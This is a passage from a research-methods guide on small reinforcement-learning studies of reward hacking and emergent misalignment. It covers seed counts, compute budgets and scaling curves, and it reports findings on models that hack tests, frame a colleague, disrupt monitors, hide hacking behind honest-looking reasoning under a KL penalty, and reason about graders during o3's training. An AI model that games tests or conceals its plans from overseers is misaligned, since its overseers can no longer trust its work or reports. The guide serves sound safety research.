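| Controls with loopholes closed | 4 models | 4 |
| Hacks described in documents | 4 models × 2 seeds | 8 |
| Controls with loopholes closed, assuming one per model | 4 models | 4 |
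| **Core design** | | **28** |
| Documents and prompt together | 4 models × 2 seeds | 8 |
| Inoculation prompts | 1 model × 6 wordings | 6 |
| Styles of hint | 1 model × at least 3 styles × 4 values of β | at least 12 |

The total is at least 54 runs, or about 50 if some served two purposes, not counting the failed attempts that led to this design. A configuration error produced the runs that combined documents and prompt.

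Even so, the design has few repeats. If two hackable runs both score higher on misalignment than two controls, chance alone would produce this result one time in six, because there are six ways to divide four scores into two pairs. Testing more answers from each model makes each score more precise but does not change this probability. *Shallow Beliefs* compared five runs with four, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of five and four, so the probability is 0.008. With four hackable runs and three controls there are 35 ways, which is enough to get below 5% if the scores do not overlap. Doing this for four models and both ways of supplying the knowledge would take 56 runs, twice the core design.

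### What happened

| How the model learned about the hacks | Which models learned to hack | Highest average misalignment | Frame Colleague in that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | all four, at most values of β | 8.6% (Olmo 32B, in the test of hint styles) | 24% |
| Documents | both Olmo models, neither gpt-oss model | 12.8% (Olmo 7B) | 65% |
| Documents and prompt | all four | 14.8% (Olmo 7B) | 71% |

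Hacking was easy to reproduce when the prompt described it. The gpt-oss models failed to learn it from documents, but this probably reflects those models more than the method, because Hu and colleagues later got hacking from documents alone in all four of their models, which were Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained for 500 GRPO steps.

The misalignment was much less even. In the run that averaged 14.8%, the model framed its colleague 71% of the time but scored 3% on Monitor Disruption, 4.4% on one set of questions and 10.5% on the other. These four scores average 22.2%, but each published average matches the sum of the four scores divided by six, apparently because two tests the group had dropped still count as zeros. The averages need to be recalculated before they are compared with another study's.

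The control runs matter as much as the hacking runs. Olmo 7B became more misaligned even with the loopholes closed, so the rise in its 12.8% run was less clearly significant than Olmo 32B's smaller scores. The documents also raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. *Shallow Beliefs* found a similar rise with documents that presented hacking as acceptable, so the control model in this design also needs to be trained on the documents.

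For comparison, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on examples of insecure code, a standard way to cause emergent misalignment. This raised its average score by only about 4%. Reinforcement learning therefore did about as much harm on these tests as a method known to cause misalignment, so a low score may partly reflect the tests.

### Hacking that collapsed and returned

In several long runs, the policy learned to hack, its reward fell to nearly zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. The clearest case was Olmo 32B on APPS, an easier set of programming problems. In one of the prompted Olmo 32B runs, the policy also learned to hack and then stopped hacking.

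This differs from the early dip that Wu and Tang saw, where the first attempts at hacking failed and earned nothing. Here the hacks had been working, so the fall in reward was more likely a breakdown in training than a return to honest work. The group has no explanation for the fall and does not know whether it matters for safety. A hacking rate that falls towards zero is therefore ambiguous on its own. If the reward from honest solutions rises at the same time, the policy may have changed strategy, but if all reward disappears, a researcher would need to check for garbled outputs before concluding that the policy has stopped hacking.

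### Less faithful reasoning under a KL penalty

Golechha and colleagues also found an effect that they had not seen in MacDiarmid and colleagues' paper. Olmo hacked about as often when trained with the penalty (β = 0.02) as without it (β = 0), but with the penalty its reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, even though the system prompt required its reasoning to match its output. Misalignment was higher without the penalty, when the model reasoned openly about hacking.

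The group was cautious about these first comparisons, which had few seeds. It later ran three seeds of Olmo 32B with and without the penalty, and the effect appeared consistently. Applying the penalty only to the code, not the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

A plausible mechanism is that the penalty, which covers every token including the reasoning, discourages the policy from writing out plans to hack. The starting model seldom writes such plans, so writing one moves the policy away from it, while ordinary problem-solving text does not. With only three simple hacks, the policy can write one without planning it, so it can earn full reward with the smallest penalty by reasoning normally and then writing hacked code. If a hack needed real planning, the policy would have to keep that reasoning to earn the reward.

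Experiments that vary β also depend on how the software calculates the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that incorrect gradients for the KL penalty have spread to widely used libraries. A common GRPO implementation averages this over the generated tokens:

r − log r − 1, where r = π₀ ÷ π

π is the policy's probability for a token and π₀ is the starting model's. The average is a valid estimate of the KL divergence, but with the samples held fixed, its gradient is (1 − r) × ∇log π. Averaged over the policy's samples, that is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy. The trainer then mainly penalises the policy for dropping text that the starting model would have written, and only weakly for adding text that it would not. Both versions favour ordinary-looking reasoning, but not necessarily to the same degree. AISI released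 its settings and a guide to repeating the work in standard TRL, but not its own training code, so outsiders cannot check which version it used.

### Testing the explanations for uneven misalignment

Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show more misalignment, but their own results are mixed. With plain-English hints in the prompt and no KL penalty, Olmo 32B averaged 6.4% and Olmo 7B 4.0%, but with documents the smaller model scored higher. An explanation based on size alone is also hard to reconcile with *Shallow Beliefs*, which found strong misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B, a model well within the range of sizes AISI tested. Training took only 24 GRPO steps on 103 problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The five runs that learned to hack had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such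 rise. These scores average ten measures, most of them different from AISI's, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's results.

The number of hacks is another possible cause. With only three, a policy can memorise each one, and the group suspects that a larger variety would teach a general drive to seek reward and so cause more misalignment. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. Llama became misaligned with a few fixed hacks that the prompt hinted at. Khursheed and colleagues borrowed their varied environments from researchers who had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in them, without hints or documents, and found essentially no broad misalignment. These studies also differ in other ways, so a fair test would change only the number of hacks.

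Differences in post-training are harder to rule out. Golechha and colleagues propose that open models have a weaker sense of their own character, so they are less likely to conclude from bad behaviour that they are bad models. If so, training a character into the model first should increase misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b. They used synthetic documents about a written set of rules, example answers, and 60 steps of GRPO in which a judge checked whether answers followed the rules. The models then learned to hack in hackable coding environments, but severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero, as it did without character training. This is evidence against the explanation, but only for one 20-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. Something in OpenAI's own post-training could still make the gpt-oss family resistant.

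On software-repair tasks with contradictory tests, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of gpt-oss-20b's, apparently because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. Adding questions about the rules to about a quarter of the training did not reduce hacking.

Differences in grading account for some of the gap with Anthropic's results. The original graders, which suited Claude, marked some open models as misaligned for garbled text, for discussing autonomy in the abstract, or for replying that they had no goals. Another test required the model to decode a simple cipher, which most open models could not do, so they scored 0%. Golechha and colleagues replaced the graders with a single one that flags only clear ill intent. This lowers the scores but doesn't explain why Olmo 7B and gpt-oss-120b score differently under the same grader.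 A researcher who saves the transcripts can score them with both the original and replacement graders without any new training.

Low misalignment also makes it hard to test remedies. In AISI's six inoculation runs with Olmo 7B, the highest scores on the two scenario tests came from inoculated models, but the rates were low and the error bars were wide. In *Shallow Beliefs*, where hacking caused clear misalignment, inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

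### Hacks that pass between models

A model that hacks without becoming broadly misaligned can still lead other models that use its work to hack. Hu and colleagues tested this by presenting two of their document-trained models to other models as teammates. The other models saw several of the hacker's passing solutions to different problems, then wrote their own. After ten examples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 hacked in only 0.4%, and most open models stayed near zero. Versions of the source model that had skipped either the documents or the reinforcement learning passed on almost no hacking.

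The group also derived when hacks spread along a chain in which each model learns from the previous one's passing work. Suppose a small share x of that work is hacked and each model sees k examples. The chance of seeing exactly one hack is then about kx. If one hacked example leads the model to hack with probability θ, and it solves a problem honestly with probability u, the hacked share of the next round's passing work is about

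x × kθ ÷ u

The hacks spread if kθ ÷ u is above 1. With five examples and θ at 0.1, this ratio is 1.25 for a model that solves 40% of the problems honestly and 0.63 for one that solves 80%. Hacks therefore spread more easily on harder tasks, as they do in training. In one chain on hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks became more common at each stage, as did code comments justifying them.

A separate model that reviewed each submission blocked most hacks but also rejected some legitimate solutions. Showing it that the tests had passed usually made it approve more hacks. These follow-up experiments only require sampling from trained models, so a group that already has a hacking model can run them without more reinforcement learning.

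## Deciding how long to train, and what appears only in long runs

Most of the safety experiments described so far lasted between 24 and 800 steps. Laboratories train for much longer, and OpenAI has reported a change in a model's reasoning that grew over part of one such run. Someone planning a small experiment has to judge how many steps a behaviour needs to have a fair chance of appearing, and whether some behaviours appear only at a scale that no small experiment can reach.

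### How far apart the scales are

The table compares Wong's run with much larger ones. Khatri and colleagues cite the figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and for ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small reasoning model for an unusually long time.

| Run | Model size | GPU-hours | Processor | Multiple of Wong's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, test overwriting | 4B | 12 | H200 | 1 |
| ProRL | 1.5B | 16,000 | | 1,300 |
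| Khatri and colleagues, comparison runs | 8B | 16,000 | GB200 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | 100,000 | H800 | 8,300 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 8B | 100,000 | GB200 | 8,300 |

The GPU-hours in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the work done in an hour depends on the GPU and the size of the model. The speed of text generation depends mostly on memory speed, and by Nvidia's specifications an H200 reads memory about 1.4 times as fast as an H800. At that ratio, 100,000 H800-hours of generation would take about 70,000 hours on H200s. Model size matters even more, because an 8-billion-parameter model produces far more text per GPU-hour than a 671-billion-parameter one. The two runs of 100,000 GPU-hours therefore gave their policies very different amounts of practice.

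Step counts are not a good common measure either. ProRL took about 2,000 steps, ten times as many as Wong's run, but used 1,300 times as many GPU-hours. Studies are easier to compare if they also report the number of rollouts and tokens.

For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. Laboratories have since devoted more compute to it. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios do not give the GPU-hours used in any of the four runs.

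### Fitting a curve to a long run

Khatri and colleagues spent their 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. Every 100 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted this curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

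For the group's final recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, A was 0.610, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. Assume that the pass rate started at 0.30. After 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542 ÷ 8,000)^1.92 is 0.111, so the policy has made 1 ÷ 1.111, or 90%, of its gain, and its pass rate is

0.30 + 0.31 × 0.90 = 0.58

Another 8,000 GPU-hours raise it to 0.60. That increase is no larger than the group's error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling.

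The group fitted the curve to the first half of each run and compared its predictions with the second half. For its recipe, the two agreed closely, even when extrapolating from 50,000 GPU-hours to 100,000. An ordinary power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 1.0 for a run that levelled off near 0.65.

A method that does better early in training can still end up worse. Raising the cap on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised C_mid to 11,272 GPU-hours and the ceiling to 0.645. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of values, again assuming a start of 0.30.

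| GPU-hours | Cap of 14,000 tokens | Cap of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a comparison of the two caps at 16,000 would have favored the one with the lower ceiling. Larger batches showed the same pattern. Some popular recipes never reached their predicted ceiling because training became unstable. The group's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

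The same ambiguity affects tests of safeguards. One safeguard might lower the ceiling on hacking, while another only delays hacking by raising C_mid. In a short run, both would reduce hacking relative to the control, and only a longer run would distinguish them.

The curve is little help in planning such a run. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about 1,000 steps, because the reward rises almost linearly at first and less stable methods often stall there. Wong's run used less than 1% of that compute. At 12 GPU-hours, the formula gives 0.003% of the eventual gain, yet Wong's policy had by then gone from almost no hacking to 79%. Measuring the curve would also take more compute than the training, since one test of 16,000 answers takes about 3.7 GPU-hours at the pace of Wong's run, and four tests would exceed the run's total.

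### What newer scaling studies add

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that most runs with limited compute end long before the plateau. They compared the sigmoid with a simpler law that has no ceiling, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Meta reported gains of this form for its Muse Spark model.

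The group trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with 512 prompts and 16 answers per step. They fitted a logarithmic law and a sigmoid law to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The two laws were nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic law, while a run that also included 5,000 coding problems flattened out as the sigmoid law predicted. Extrapolation worked well for mathematics tests but was unreliable for coding and planning. Even this short schedule produced 1.6 million rollouts by step 200, 32 times as many as Wong's run.

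To study the effect of model size, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The share of test problems that a model got wrong, L, followed

log L = −k × log C + E

so each doubling of compute multiplied the errors by 2^−k. Larger models had a higher k, meaning that they learned more from the same compute, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. Early on, the 32-billion model even beat the 72-billion one at equal compute, because it could take more steps. The formula has no plateau short of a perfect score, so it can only describe the rising part of a run like those of Khatri and colleagues.

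Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They could use small runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but only when they replaced the average game score with a rating based on which agent did better in each game. In one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. A hacking rate is at least as hard to predict from small runs as a game score, since it can stay near zero for a long time and then jump.

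### How many steps a rare behaviour needs

All these studies measure task performance. For hacking, the recipes in the earlier sections support a rougher estimate. The policy first has to produce the hack by chance, and the hack then has to spread:

steps ≈ 1 ÷ (p × M) + d × log₂(target rate ÷ p)

Here p is the baseline rate, M is the number of rollouts per step, and d is the number of steps the hacking rate takes to double. The table uses Wong's 256 rollouts per step, a doubling time of 12 steps and a target rate of 20%.

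| Baseline rate | Steps until the first hack, on average | Steps to grow to 20% | Total steps | H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Wong's model) | 4 | 94 | 98 | 6 |
| 0.009% | 43 | 133 | 177 | 11 |
| 0.0009% | 434 | 173 | 607 | 36 |
| 0.00009% | 4,340 | 213 | 4,553 | 273 |

A hack a thousand times rarer than Wong's would need about 46 times as many steps, nearly all of them spent waiting for it to appear. It would look like a behaviour that appears only in long runs, although a 4-billion-parameter model could show it for less than $1,000 at the late-2025 price. The keyword experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model are consistent with this, since rarer words took longer to spread but still spread.

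The estimate assumes that the baseline rate stays constant during the wait and that the trainer reinforces the first hack. It also extrapolates the doubling time from one easy hack that worked on every problem. Hacks that work on only a few problems should spread more slowly, as EleutherAI's did.

Training for longer is an inefficient way to search for a rare hack. If 51,200 rollouts contain no hack, the rate is probably below 0.006%, and doubling the run only halves that upper bound. Seeding the hack with a few demonstrations is faster.

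If the hack appears in trial runs, a reasonable length is about twice the step at which half of the rollouts hack. This allows for differences between seeds, which caused an average error of about a quarter in Deng and colleagues' forecasts of that step. It also leaves time to notice a hack that collapses and returns, as in AISI's long runs. Every condition should run for the same length, chosen before the main comparison begins.

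### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

The best evidence that something changes over a long run comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), which examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. For instance, a model with an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

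A narrower measure is how often the model's reasoning mentioned that a scenario looked like a test of its alignment. This rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although the training included no alignment environments, and stayed at zero on capability evaluations. Metagaming overall increased on both kinds of evaluation.

OpenAI checked whether the model's metagaming increased simply because it was writing more. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The change also depended on incentives. In one test, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased over training when it learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

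As training went on, the model searched for an assumed grader more often. Someone who logged only confirmed hacks would have missed this change, because successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments during this period. OpenAI also found no sign of the broad misaligned persona seen in studies of emergent misalignment. It has since seen metagaming increase in newer runs too.

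Measuring metagaming only in the finished model would have given a confusing picture. Between the end of this training and deployment, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario, barely changed in the impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%) and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test about deployment. The company does not yet know whether the fall in the log scenario happened because the model's motives improved or because it stopped writing such thoughts down.

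### Testing the claim that it takes a long run

Waiting for a rare behaviour to appear cannot explain o3's change. A behaviour that starts at 2% would appear about five times in every 256 rollouts, so the policy has plenty of examples from the beginning. If it doubled as quickly as the behaviour in Wong's run, it would pass 20% within about 45 steps. Reasoning about graders probably grows more slowly because it only sometimes helps to earn reward, whereas replacing the tests earned full reward every time.

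Besides lasting longer, a long run at a laboratory starts from a stronger model than a small run does and covers many kinds of task. The model's pre-training text may also discuss AI evaluations. The table lists the evidence that comes closest to isolating each factor.

| Factor | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Checkpoints from o3's run, where awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% | The model also grew more capable and met more tasks |
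| Model capability | Tan and colleagues trained one family at seven sizes on the same problems | They measured mathematics, not hacking or reasoning about graders |
| Variety of tasks | Cheng and colleagues trained the same model with and without coding problems | They measured task performance |
| Prior knowledge | Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before training, and Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to hack | The behaviour was a specific hack |

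The effects of training steps and model capability are hard to separate, because training makes a model more capable. Khatri and colleagues found that a large mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Results that require a long run with a small model may therefore require only a short run with a large one.

The evidence on variety is mixed even for ordinary performance. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of mathematics problems, up to 25 repeats did no clear harm, but 100 led to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of a set of competition programming tasks that a model could solve in up to 1,024 attempts. That share moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the opposite direction after training on mathematics and coding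 together. Neither result shows whether a wider range of graders teaches a model to reason about graders in general, though that seems plausible.

What a model learned before reinforcement learning may matter more than you would expect from the length of the run. In the five scenarios OpenAI studied most closely, the model used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, so the association may well come from text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning.

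It is unclear whether long reinforcement learning runs teach a model new skills or only make it use existing ones more often. ProRL's long training reportedly uncovered solution strategies that the starting model lacked. When Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B before and after training, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 answers by the starting model. But a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. In the group's theoretical model, training only changes how often the policy picks strategies it already has, and this alone can make it solve more problems. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also suggest that prior knowledge matters, since longer pre-training on human play consistently improved the chance that at least one of many attempts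 succeeded.

Studies of long laboratory runs have documented the gradual growth of unprompted reasoning about graders, but none tested whether a small run with the right starting knowledge would produce it. Some elements of this behavior do appear in short runs. For example, AISI's Olmo 32B reasoned openly about hacking when the prompt described the hacks and training had no KL penalty.

A small experiment could separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of information about grading. The researcher would train two copies of a model for 800 steps, one of which had first been given documents about how answers are graded in AI training, and test both at steps 200 and 800. The step-200 checkpoints make separate short runs unnecessary, so one seed would take 96 GPU-hours at the pace of Wong's run, or about $330.

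### Using checkpoints and continued training

Testing saved checkpoints takes less compute than any other way of seeing when a behaviour changes, and storage rarely limits how many a researcher can save. Performance tends to follow the logarithm of compute, so checkpoints at steps 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 cover the changes better than six at equal intervals. Outside researchers can use Olmo's checkpoints but not o3's. Xiong and colleagues could see the gains in readability slow down only because they tested many points in the same runs.

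By continuing to train a finished open model, a small group can study a policy that has already had far more reinforcement learning than the group could afford. This works well for testing how such a policy responds to a new reward, including one with a loophole. It is a poor substitute for a longer original run, because the added compute is relatively small and the new tasks and reward will usually differ from the original ones. If performance follows the logarithm of compute, adding 100 GPU-hours to 16,000 gives less than 1% of the gain from doubling the compute.

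### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model guided by what its grader rewards and one guided by what its developers intend behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell these models apart without further reinforcement learning. They change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measure how much its behaviour shifts to match. They call this dependence reward-seeking.

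Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the group's shorter account, explains that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without ever thinking about rewards. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may disbelieve it or treat it as a test. The group instead used synthetic documents, the technique with which AISI taught its models about hacks:

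1. Choose a harmless choice in coding style, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) against ordinary loops.
2. Write a description of a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which users prefer loops. A language model expands each into about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, such as blog posts and company memos.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets together, about 20 million tokens. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
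4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The opposing preference is essential. When the group instilled only one preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a change in style could have come from a wish to please the user. With the two in conflict, the model has to side with one of them. The measure is

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the grader prefers its opposite)

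where logit(r) is log(r ÷ (1 − r)). It keeps growing as rates approach 0 or 100%, where a plain difference would have no room left.

The group applied this to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) on three style choices, in both directions, took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a benchmark of practical programming exercises.

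A second experiment was about honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
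| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The experiment showed that it mostly stopped when it believed the grader valued honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, probably because all of them discussed honesty, so the differences are more informative than the absolute rates. A second scenario, about falsifying logs, gave a similar pattern.

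To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in nearly every case, but on three of four evaluations it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, which the researchers think partly explains the error. The measure is therefore more reliable for comparing checkpoints of one model than for determining whom a single model is trying to please.

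The method also gives the best evidence that an intervention can strengthen this tendency without a new frontier training run. After Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack, the average difference in the grader's favour on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had learned hacking less thoroughly. Both models had already been through their developers' training, so the result does not show that hacking alone would produce the tendency in a model without that training.

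A small group could afford a reduced version of the test. Comparing the grader with users on three style choices takes six fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. At the July 2026 Tinker price for Qwen3-8B, $0.44 per million tokens, each copy costs $8.80, and four checkpoints cost $211. Generating the documents once, 120 million tokens at $1.00 per million, adds about $120. Adding a control pair without the grader, such as users against the fictional law, raises the total to about $600. Without a control, a growing gap could mean only that later checkpoints absorb the documents better.

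The group has tested the method only on large models. A 4-billion-parameter policy may lack a clear concept of a grader for the documents to change. A small study should therefore first fine-tune a copy of the policy to seek high scores from the grader, then check that the gap detects this behavior.

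## Budgeting a whole study

Most of the prices so far are for a single run or test. A study also needs pilots, controls and repeats, and these can cost far more than the run described in its methods section.

### One published bill

Renting processors for Wong's standard run cost about $41. The whole project cost $7,909 in November and December 2025, or about 193 times as much, according to Wong's funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects.

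| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPU rental from Vast.ai | $6,300 |
| GPU rental from Runpod | $725 |
| Calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | $884 |
| **Total** | **$7,909** |

The $7,025 in rental would pay for 171 runs at $41 each, or 117 at $60, the cost of a run with activation recording. The group published far fewer, probably 50 or 60. Of these, 36 came from 12 arms with three seeds each. The arms were two controls, plus a penalty arm and a screening arm for each of five detectors (one of them a judge model). The rest tested inoculation prompts or were single trials of other loopholes.

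At least half of the rental therefore went on something else. Wong did not itemise it, but a project like this requires testing problem sets, prompts and learning rates before choosing a final recipe, rerunning crashed jobs, and paying for machines while someone debugs the code.

Only six published runs used the judge. If those runs made all the judge calls, the calls cost $147 per run, more than three times each run's GPU rental. Pilots probably made some of the calls, so the actual cost per run is lower.

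The same group later spent much more on *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for which it trained 670 runs at 8 to 12 H200 GPU-hours each. At the late-2025 price of $3.43 per GPU-hour, that comes to $18,000 to $28,000, not counting judge calls. Even so, the group extended only its runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, citing its budget.

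Variants of a monitor account for much of that growth. Suppose a researcher wants to test two forms of penalty, three penalty weights and three detection thresholds. Testing every combination takes 18 arms, or 180 runs with ten seeds per arm. Changing one setting at a time from a common default takes six arms, or 60 runs, but won't show whether the settings interact.

### The same work at late-2026 prices

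H200 rental prices have risen, though estimates of the increase differ widely. They rose 160% between January and the autumn of 2026, compared with 35% for the older H100, according to data from the venture capital firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. One rental company's list price rose only 21% in about a year, according to Jarvislabs' *H200 Price Guide* (2025) and *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026). The other prices in the table come from Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

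| Date | Offer | Price per H200-hour |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Jarvislabs, on demand | $3.80 |
| July 2026 | Hyperbolic, on demand | $3.49 |
| July 2026 | CoreWeave, at least eight GPUs | about $6.31 |
| October 2026 | Jarvislabs, on demand | $4.59 |
| October 2026 | Jarvislabs, interruptible | $2.29 |
| October 2026 | Nebius, on demand | $5.40 |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied market price | $6.88 |

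Wong spent $7,025 on roughly 2,050 GPU-hours. The same hours would cost $9,400 at $4.59 per GPU-hour and $14,100 at $6.88. The budgets below use these two hourly prices as their limits. The higher price followed a 14.7% rise in one week, so it may not last.

Whether the H200 or the H100 is cheaper for text generation depends on rental prices. Judging by memory bandwidth, an hour of generation on an H200 would take about 1.4 hours on an H100. That work costs $5.40 on the H200 and $6.30 on the H100 at Nebius's October prices, but $6.88 and $4.13 at late-November market prices. The H100 has less memory, but this matters little for a 4-billion-parameter model with short answers.

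Interruptible machines cost half as much at Jarvislabs, but the owner can take them back at any time. If Wong's run saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, each interruption would lose 25 steps on average, or 1.5 GPU-hours ($3.40). It would take about eight interruptions to cancel out the $28 saving. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's state and the position in the data, or the run will continue differently after a restart.

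GPUs can also be hard to get. On-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

### How many seeds an all-or-nothing result needs

Runs with a loophole tend to end either clean or badly hacked, so each run gives little more than a yes or a no. If a safeguard fails in a share f of runs, the chance that n seeds all come out clean is

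(1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of runs in which the safeguard fails | Missed by 3 seeds | Missed by 5 seeds | Missed by 10 seeds | Seeds needed to see a failure 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| One in three | 30% | 13% | 1.7% | 8 |
| 40% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% | 6 |

Screening with perfect labels matches the last row, since it failed in four of ten runs of 400 steps. At that rate, a study with three seeds would have had a 22% chance of including no failures.

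Going from three seeds to ten adds seven runs to each arm. At 12 GPU-hours per run, the extra runs cost $386 per arm at $4.59 per GPU-hour and $578 at $6.88. For five arms, they cost $1,900 to $2,900. This is a modest price for cutting the chance of missing a failure from 30% to 1.7%, if the failure occurs in one in three runs.

At 95% confidence, ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and three such runs with a rate of up to 63%.

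Ten seeds are enough to tell a good safeguard from no safeguard, but often too few to rank two safeguards. If the unprotected model hacks in all ten runs and the protected model hacks in three of ten, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.003). If one safeguard fails once in ten runs and another fails four times, equally good safeguards would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Separating true failure rates of 10% and 40% takes 30 or more seeds per safeguard.

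A researcher who only wants to know whether a safeguard ever fails can run seeds one at a time and stop at the first failure. With a one-in-three failure rate and a limit of ten seeds, this takes 2.9 runs on average. It gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, because any arm with a failure stops right after it. The researcher should therefore fix the stopping rule before the first run.

Using the same seeds in every arm requires no extra compute. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered a comparison of two GRPO arms with identical programming tasks, seeds and compute, where one arm was rewarded using the original, leaky tests. Shared seeds give both arms the problems in the same order, and problem order affected when hacking began in Deng and colleagues' runs. The match is imperfect because the two policies start to differ as soon as their rewards do.

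### A keyword study with one model

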